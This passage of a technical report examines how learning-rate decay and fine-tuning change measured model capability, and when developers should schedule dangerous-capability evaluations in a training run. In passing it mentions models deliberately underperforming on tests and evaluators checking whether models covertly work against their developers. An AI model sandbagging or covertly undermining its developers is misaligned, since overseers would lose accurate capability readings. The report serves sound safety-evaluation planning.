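where $\kappa$ is the curvature in the direction of the move. Take the 1-billion-weight models, where the decayed one starts 0.071 nats ahead. Suppose it is 2.5 times as sharp and both models move equally far. If the raw model forgets $F$ nats, the decayed one forgets $2.5F$, and the raw model catches up once $1.5F$ exceeds 0.071, which means $F$ above 0.05. Fine-tuning can easily do that much damage. When Watts and colleagues fine-tuned models of 60 million weights on code, the pretraining loss of the ordinarily trained model rose by about 0.5.

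Their experiments on decay length are consistent with this. A 20% decay gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the shortest they tried, 5%, gave the best trade-off between learning code and keeping general ability. Higher peak rates also helped. However, their models were tiny, and they did not test a run without decay. Their gains from a flatter model were smallest on Tülu 3, the data that Yano and colleagues used, probably because it resembles ordinary web text. Fine-tuning on narrower data might therefore favour a raw checkpoint more.

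The direct evidence that sharpness caused the difference is weak. Across the schedules at 1 billion weights, Yano and colleagues found a correlation of −0.709 between sharpness and the score after fine-tuning. With seven models, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

Sharpness also depends on the scale of the weights. Many layers of a language model are scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying their weights by a constant $c$ leaves the output unchanged. But it divides their curvature by $c^2$, so a model with weights 1.6 times as large looks 2.5 times as flat. Long training at a high rate tends to produce large weights. This would explain why the constant-rate models had a best fine-tuning rate of 0.0003, while most of the decayed ones did best at 0.0001. Yano and colleagues report no weight sizes, so this remains a guess.

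Even if the explanation is right, decay does not have to leave a sharp model. Watts and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which steers training towards flat regions by computing each gradient at a slightly worse point nearby. SAM doubles the computation per step, so they used it only in the last stretch. After 50 billion tokens of mid-training with SAM, an openly released model with 1 billion weights had a base score of 42.9, compared with 43.2 for the normal method with the same learning-rate decay. After fine-tuning on Tülu 3, the SAM model had lost 35% less of its benchmark performance than the other model.

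### Evidence that annealing helps, or makes no difference

Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has reported nearly the opposite. Its notes on the run *916 Tootsie Hypnotic Spoonbill* describe an earlier attempt in which lowering an 8-billion-parameter model's learning rate further gave better results after fine-tuning, until the rate fell below roughly 0.00003 and the loss began to rise. According to Marin's retrospective on the model, the final cooldown ended at 12.75 trillion tokens, far more training than in any run by Yano and colleagues.

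*Experiment 950*, another of the project's tests, compared a WSD schedule with two cosine schedules. All three models reached similar losses, but the WSD model had the largest weights, was slightly harder to fine-tune and scored lower on AlpacaEval in several runs. More time at a high rate therefore made fine-tuning worse in this test, which the project attributed to the large weights. These are working notes rather than controlled studies, and Marin adjusted its plans as it went. But they come from a training run of realistic length, and they are a good reason not to assume that constant-rate models always have an advantage.

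Tian and colleagues report a third kind of result, in which the model that led before fine-tuning stayed ahead afterward. They fine-tuned their merged model and their decayed model with the same settings for five epochs (passes through the data). The merged model then averaged 64.07 and the decayed one 62.90, a lead of 1.2 points. Before fine-tuning, the lead was 1.3 points on a different set of benchmarks. Neither model is a raw checkpoint, since merging also removes most of the noise. However, the merged model comes from a run that never used a low learning rate, so it may combine low noise with a flat region of the loss. If Yano and colleagues are right, that would be the best starting point for fine-tuning, but nobody seems to have compared raw, merged and annealed versions of one model after fine-tuning.

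The length of pretraining may matter more than the decay. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes models that perform worse after fine-tuning when pretraining continues past some point, and leaves open what part the optimizer plays. The results from Yano and colleagues fit this pattern. Training the 1-billion-weight models on 2 trillion tokens instead of 350 billion raised their scores before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning, all seven longer-trained models scored lower than their shorter-trained counterparts on both MMLU and TruthfulQA. For the constant-rate model, MMLU fell from 35.9 to 34.5 and TruthfulQA from 43.4 to 38.7, a bigger change than any the schedule made. The batch size also changed, so the extra tokens may not be the only cause.

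A fine-tuned checkpoint from the middle of a run could score higher than the fine-tuned final model, so a developer doing a mid-run evaluation can't assume that the last checkpoint will be the most capable.

### Fine-tuning a checkpoint before testing it

These results suggest that developers can estimate what a run can yield by fine-tuning the raw checkpoint directly and testing the result, instead of using an annealing branch or a merge.

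This works partly because fine-tuning also anneals the learning rate. Yano and colleagues used a cosine schedule that ended at zero. They trained on 90% of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 conversations in batches of 128, which took about 6,600 steps. That is in the range a learning-rate decay needs.

How much noise fine-tuning removes depends heavily on its rate. In the one-weight model, suppose that the best value and the curvature are the same for the fine-tuning data as for the pretraining text. After $N$ steps of a cosine schedule starting at rate $\eta$, the share of the original excess loss that remains is

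$$e^{-N\eta h}$$

leaving out new noise, which fades as the rate reaches zero. The table takes a direction with $\eta h = 0.01$ at the pretraining rate of 0.0003.

| Starting rate for fine-tuning | Excess loss left after 6,600 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.0003 | Almost none |
| 0.00003 | 0.1% |
| 0.00001 | 11% |
| 0.000001 | 80% |

Fine-tuning at the lowest rate leaves a raw checkpoint mostly unannealed. That may be why the constant-rate 8-billion-weight model, fine-tuned at 0.000001 after mid-training, scored slightly lower on average than its decayed counterpart on the six benchmarks other than GSM8K. A fine-tuning recipe tuned on annealed models can therefore make a raw checkpoint look weaker than it is, so the developer should also try a few higher rates.

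Fine-tuning corrects only the weights that its data exercise. If no example involves chemistry, the steep directions that matter for chemistry keep much of their noise, and the model may also forget some of what it knew. Fine-tuning also does not teach the model what it would have learned from the remaining pretraining or from a richer mid-training mix. Scores from fine-tuned and base models don't belong on one curve, because a fine-tuned model answers instructions while a base model continues text. For dangerous-capability tests, the fine-tuning examples should not teach the model to refuse, or the score will measure refusals.

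Sweeping the fine-tuning learning rate takes fewer tokens than an annealing branch. Even if every conversation filled 2,048 tokens, one pass over the Tülu 3 training set would take 1.7 billion tokens, so trying eight rates would take 14 billion. A 10% annealing branch from the end of the 350-billion-token run would take 35 billion. The gap widens for longer runs because the fine-tuning set stays the same size. For one of the 210-billion-token branches in LLM-jp-4, the sweep would take about 7% as many tokens as the branch.

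A developer can also fine-tune a merged model alongside the raw one for the same price and use the better score. This is a safer way to get an upper estimate of what the run can do than assuming either side of the disagreement about decay is right.

### Models that depend on reinforcement learning

Many recent models get large gains from reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely. No published study seems to have applied the same RL to raw and annealed checkpoints from one run. Yano et al. and Watts et al. both leave RL to future work.

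*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) has the closest result. It applied RL directly to checkpoints from early in pretraining. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, generally also had a higher pass@k after RL. If that holds for differences caused by the learning rate, a gain in pass@k from annealing would persist after RL.

One reason to expect this at the start of RL is that a model can only learn from problems it sometimes solves. If annealing raises the chance of getting each token right from 99% to 99.2%, as in the earlier GSM8K example, but a solution takes 500 tokens, the chance of a full solution rises from 0.7% to 1.8%. With 16 attempts per problem, the raw model finds at least one solution to 10% of such problems and the annealed model to 25%, which gives the annealed model two and a half times as many problems to learn from.

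Other evidence suggests that the gap would narrow. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments that RL added less when pretraining had covered more of the task. The largest gain was in a model with only limited exposure to difficult problems, which improved by over 22 points of pass@128 on the hardest problems, as graded by the number of operations they need. A raw checkpoint might therefore have more to gain, as long as it is good enough for RL to get started.

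*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) reports that scores straight after mid-training did not reliably identify the best model to start RL from. Its sweep covered one, two or four mid-training passes at two peak learning rates, with thousands of RL updates after each run. Two passes at the higher rate, 0.0002, gave the best result after RL in both settings tested. The sweep varied the peak rate and the number of passes, so it doesn't show what a final decay would do.

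Short RL runs are not a reliable way to tell whether the gain survives post-training. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a mid-trained model started RL about two points ahead of its base model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and kept that lead through 20 steps. The experiment used one random seed, and 20 steps are too few to show how much RL adds. To find out whether annealing matters for a model that will go through RL, a developer would have to run RL on raw, merged and annealed versions of the same checkpoint, with at least two seeds each, until their scores stop climbing quickly.

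## When to schedule capability evaluations

Merges, annealing branches and quick fine-tuning let a developer estimate part-way through a run what the finished model will be able to do, but the developer still has to decide when to make these estimates. Published rules tie evaluations to compute used, the calendar or the next stage of development, and a learning-rate decay can make a model much more capable without triggering an evaluation under any of them.

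### What developers have committed to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, now schedules risk assessments mainly by calendar. Under version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it also analyses an individual model when it releases one that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. The policy sets no compute threshold that triggers tests during training, and it doesn't mention the learning rate.

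An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a compute trigger. In October 2024, the company set the interval between comprehensive assessments at "4× Effective Compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". Effective compute is the compute used multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. The time limit had been three months. According to Anthropic's (2026) review of the policy's first year, the company extended it after one round of evaluations finished three days late, because it preferred a longer interval to rushed work.

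The original policy also called for tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in scale short of a dangerous threshold. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to show this buffer. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

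OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) ties safety reviews to milestones. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before the model moves to the next stage. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Both checks would come after pretraining, so the final learning-rate decay takes place entirely within the research stage.

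A capability evaluation partway through a training run can still matter under OpenAI's rules. Models that reach Critical, the highest capability level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, need safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release them (quoted in METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

METR compared the policies of twelve companies and found that nine specify when or how often to evaluate. One of the nine is Google DeepMind's, which is built around "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly has signatories define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. A raw checkpoint may fall short of a tier that the same run will pass three weeks later, after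 annealing.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, comes closest to describing continuous testing. Some developers monitor "leading indicators" such as perplexity and benchmark scores throughout training. If these jump, the developer tests more thoroughly and may tighten security for the rest of the run. The chapter on timing does not mention the learning rate, but it notes that testing models during training poses technical problems that need more research.

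The table shows what each rule would do during the last 20 days of a 100-day run if the learning rate falls over that period.

| Rule | Trigger | Effect of the decay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 (superseded) | 4× effective compute, or six months of post-training improvements | None, since compute rises by only 25% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A report every three to six months, plus extra analysis of significantly riskier models in use | None, unless a report happens to fall due |
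| OpenAI, 2026 | Safety review before internal and external deployment | None until the company wants to use the model |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2025 | Jumps in indicators monitored during training | Probably a jump, when the run is nearly over |

Monitoring is the only one of these likely to detect the decay, but it can mislead before then. The forum suggests looking for departures from the pattern set by earlier generations of models. If that pattern comes from finished models, a run in its stable phase will look weak for 80 days and then appear to improve suddenly. The forum also notes that an unexpectedly low score may point to a faulty test or a model that is deliberately underperforming. A raw checkpoint could raise that suspicion only because its learning rate has not yet been lowered. Developers can avoid this by comparing raw checkpoints with other raw checkpoints and annealed models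 with other annealed models.

### How annealing stretches a compute interval

Suppose a developer pretrains a model for 100 days, using the same amount of compute each day and a WSD schedule that decays the learning rate over the last 20 days. The developer tests the model each time the run's total compute doubles, on about days 6, 12, 25, 50 and 100. Suppose also that the annealing gap is a compute multiple of 1.6, so a raw checkpoint matches an annealed model trained with 1.6 times less compute.

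If annealing improves a model as much as 1.6 times the compute would, the raw checkpoint on day 50 of a 100-day run performs like an annealed model from a run of about 31 days. Compute doubles between the day-50 test and the test of the finished model, but the model improves as much as an annealed model would with 3.2 times the compute.

The real step between a raw reading and a finished model is generally their compute ratio multiplied by the gap. The gap of 1.6 is uncertain, and the fitted equation in the earlier worked example gave about 2.1 for a longer run, so the table shows several possible values.

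| Value of the annealing gap | Step from day 50 to the finished model | Step from day 80 to the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| None (the earlier reading is already annealed) | 2.0× | 1.25× |
| 1.2× | 2.4× | 1.5× |
| 1.6× | 3.2× | 2.0× |
| 2.1× | 4.2× | 2.6× |

If the gap is equivalent to a factor of 1.6, a raw test meets the developer's own standard of one test per doubling only on the last day before the decay. If the gap is equivalent to a factor of 2.1, any raw test in the stable phase is too early to meet that standard.

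Larger intervals have the same problem. A developer who tests at every fourfold increase in compute and relies on a sixfold buffer appears to have a factor of 1.5 to spare. But if the earlier test used a raw checkpoint and the next model is annealed, the effective compute increase is 6.4-fold, which exceeds the buffer.

The change is also fast. In this example, 20 days of decay take the model from the equivalent of a 50-day annealed run to that of a 100-day run. The next table estimates the equivalent run length at points during the decay, assuming that the remaining share of the gap matches the remaining share of the learning rate. In practice the gains would come somewhat later, because the weights take time to settle.

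| Day of the raw reading | Equivalent annealed run, square-root decay | Equivalent annealed run, linear decay |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 days | 50 days |
| 85 | 67 days | 60 days |
| 90 | 78 days | 71 days |
| 95 | 89 days | 84 days |
| 100 | 100 days | 100 days |

Suppose a benchmark score rises by six points whenever the compute of an annealed model doubles. Extending the trend of the raw scores from day 80 would predict a gain of about two points by day 100, because compute rises by only a quarter. The actual gain would be six points. Real scores are less regular, and the compute multiple comes from loss, so the gain on a particular test could be much smaller or larger.

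A limit set in perplexity would run into the same difficulty. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. OpenAI favours basing the limits on perplexity combined with other evaluations.

Yano and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models with different learning-rate schedules. The constant-rate model ended with a perplexity of 8.3, and the best annealed model ended with 7.3. A limit that barred models with a perplexity below 8 would allow the constant-rate model and rule out the annealed one, although both had the same amount of training. To avoid this, the limit would have to apply to perplexity after annealing, either measured or forecast.

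InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges other weaknesses of perplexity. Its values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published for its own models, which come from internal code.

### A plan for a 100-day WSD run

The plan below keeps the readings sparse while the learning rate is constant and puts the most careful one before the decay.

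| Day | Model to test | Type of test | What the result can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 12, 25, 50 | Merged checkpoints, plus an annealing branch from day 25 | Automated benchmarks | An updated forecast; an earlier start on security work or on the next reading |
| 66 | An annealing branch started on day 60, with and without light fine-tuning | Targeted tests with experts, up to two weeks | The decision to start the decay on day 80, or to put safeguards in place first |
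| 85, 90, 95 | The checkpoint itself | Automated benchmarks | A pause in the decay, tighter access to the weights or an earlier full evaluation |
| 100 | The final pretrained weights | Full evaluation | The move to post-training and to any internal use |

The readings up to day 50 are mainly for establishing a trend. A branch from day 25 lets the developer check that merging gives roughly the same scores as a real decay on this run. After that, merges alone are enough until day 60. One reading is unlikely to justify stopping the run, but a trend might show that the finished model will reach a dangerous threshold. That would give the developer 50 days to hire experts, build tests and improve security. Security is the best reason to start early, because it takes a long time to improve.

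Developers can set the date of the decision reading by counting back from when they need the results. Frontier Model Forum estimates that a targeted assessment of a model close to a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. To finish a two-week assessment by day 80, testers need an annealed model on day 66. A branch that starts on day 60 and decays the learning rate over six days provides one, if it runs on separate hardware as fast as the main run. A developer without spare hardware has to interrupt the main run for six days or test a merged model instead.

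The finished model will have had 1.5 times the compute of the day-66 model, or about 0.6 of a doubling. At six points per doubling, its forecast score is about 3.6 points above the day-66 score. The developer then adds a safety margin. A reasonable minimum is the largest error the same method would have made earlier in the run, for example when predicting the day-50 score from the scores on days 12 and 25, plus the statistical error of the test.

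The margin should be wider if the final decay introduces richer data, because the earlier trend doesn't reflect that data. Training a second branch on it would show how much wider. The final decay is also more than three times as long as the branch's decay, so it will probably remove a little more noise.

If the forecast plus the margin is below the threshold, the developer can begin the decay on schedule. If the forecast is below the threshold but adding the margin reaches it, the developer can begin the decay once the safeguards for that level are in place.

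If the annealed branch reaches the threshold, the developer should treat the main run's checkpoints as already dangerous. A thief with a few stable-phase checkpoints could average them in minutes or, with enough hardware, run the decay. The developer should therefore base its weight security on the annealed branch's score, even when the raw checkpoint scores well below the threshold.

The decay is too short for long tests, but automated benchmarks on days 85, 90 and 95 can show whether the model is following the forecast. If scores exceed the forecast by more than the margin, the developer can save the training state and stop. Stopping does little harm because the decay can continue later from the same state. The day-85 benchmarks matter most for a run with a square-root decay, since a third of the example's improvement arrives by then.

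The final weights still need a complete evaluation, however good the forecast was, because those are the weights people will use or build on. Earlier results make the evaluation quicker by showing which capabilities to examine first.

### The start of the decay as a decision

Developers using WSD choose when the decay begins and can delay it without damaging the model, so the start of the decay is a natural point for a review. Developers have already delayed other steps to work on safeguards. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* describes Anthropic postponing the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards in smaller ones.

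Following the example of the smaller runs, a developer can train a smaller model with the same data and schedule, through the end of the decay, before the large run reaches day 80. This gives an estimate of how much scores rise during the decay with the planned data mixture, which the developer can then check with a branch of the full-size run.

Delaying the learning-rate decay until experts finish their tests pauses the model's development only if training also stops. A developer who keeps training at the high learning rate for two more weeks will begin the decay on day 94 and end it on day 114, and the finished model will have had 14% more compute than the one in the forecast. If the forecast is already near a threshold, the developer should stop the run and use the hardware for something else until the tests are done.

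Confirming a worrying result can also take longer than the decay. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, and it then extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. After further evaluations, *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that the model met the threshold. Confirmation took 25 days, longer than the 20-day decay in the example. A developer who waits for confirmation before taking precautions could finish training before the answer arrives, so a provisional result should be enough to trigger any measure that is easy to reverse.

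The end of training is hard to date. CNA reports that Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research on later models until 14 days after training it. If the wait is also meant to leave time for tests, it has to start from the right event. The branch from day 60 is already a complete annealed model, with two thirds of the final compute, while the main run still has a month to go. After day 100, the developer can still train further, either from the last stable-phase checkpoint or by raising the learning rate and continuing from the annealed model, as WSD-S does.

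A rule can cover both cases if it applies to sets of weights instead of runs. Each time a developer finishes a decay or merges checkpoints, they should evaluate the result as a new model before using it for anything except evaluation, unless a more capable model from the same run has already passed the same tests. Without this rule, a branch made for measurement could later be used as a research assistant without being tested.

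### A plan for a cosine run

A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate from the first days after warmup, so developers don't choose a date to begin annealing. The table shows what remains at several points of a 100-day cosine run that ends at zero.

| Day | Learning rate, share of peak | Summed learning rate so far, share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 75% | 61% |
| 50 | 50% | 82% |
| 67 | 25% | 94% |
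| 80 | 10% | 99% |

By day 67 the model has made nearly all its progress along the slow direction and lost three quarters of its noise, so a review then would come too late to prevent much. The main decision has to come by day 50. With two weeks for the tests, the developer needs an annealed model by day 36, from a merge or a short branch. The forecast then has to cover a 2.8-fold increase in compute, compared with 1.5-fold in the WSD plan, so it needs a wider margin.

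After that, automated evaluations on days 50 and 67 can check the forecast. Scheduling them at equal drops in the learning rate, rather than after equal numbers of days, puts more of them in the period when the noise is falling fastest.

The cosine run is easier to test in one way, because the day-80 checkpoint is already close to the final model. The developer can start the full evaluation on that checkpoint, have the results two weeks later, and repeat only the most important tests on the final weights. This doesn't work if the last part of the run switches to richer data.

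A compute trigger may need less correction under a cosine schedule, since the equation from Tissue and colleagues predicts that a mid-run checkpoint will be slightly ahead of a cosine run planned to end at that point. The small models trained by Hu and colleagues behaved differently, so the developer should check this on smaller runs first.

### Whether the extra readings are worth their cost

The branches from days 25 and 60 use 2.5 and 6 days of compute, together 8.5% of the pretraining run. That is a lot for a measurement, but a developer who trusts merges can skip the first branch. OpenAI has accepted a substantial overhead for safety in its new monitoring system, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the compute for the inference it covers, though that percentage is relative to inference rather than pretraining.

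Staff time may be a tighter limit. Anthropic found that its original three-month interval made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. The plan above could have the same effect if every reading involved experts, so it includes only two expert assessments, one before the decay and one at the end, and uses automated benchmarks for the rest. A developer who can add only one reading should choose the one before the decay.

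This reading matters more when the decay is shorter. If the decay lasts ten days, a two-week assessment that starts on its first day ends four days after training does. The developer could also keep the finished weights out of use until the results arrive, but the weights could still be stolen.

A stronger objection is that post-training may matter more than learning-rate decay. Yano and colleagues found that the advantage of the decayed models disappeared after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can add far more capability than either decay or supervised fine-tuning. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that benchmarks may not be informative for an early-stage model before fine-tuning. If most of a model's dangerous abilities appear during reinforcement learning, the most important tests come before, during and after that stage, where OpenAI has recently concentrated its new requirements.

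The value of testing during pretraining depends on the risk. The Frontier Model Forum points out that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only once a model is widely available, so tests close to release can cover it. Theft by a capable adversary, deception and autonomous action can matter earlier. The risk from theft depends mainly on what an adversary could get out of the weights with its own post-training, so the evaluation before the learning-rate decay should include fine-tuning. Autonomous action is a smaller concern in a pretrained model that nobody has connected to tools, so the developer can reasonably save the more expensive tests for reinforcement learning.

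Outside evaluators will also need to know where a checkpoint falls in the learning-rate schedule. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four independent organizations access to model checkpoints and other internal resources. One of them, METR, will look at alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Another, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Four months is longer than the 100-day run in the example, so a team like this could examine a model both before and after its learning rate decays.

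Such access may become a legal requirement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. A law that schedules tests by compute should require them to use annealed or merged models, or require a further test when the learning-rate decay begins. With each checkpoint, evaluators should get the learning rate as a share of its peak, the planned start and length of the decay, and the dates of any changes in the training data.
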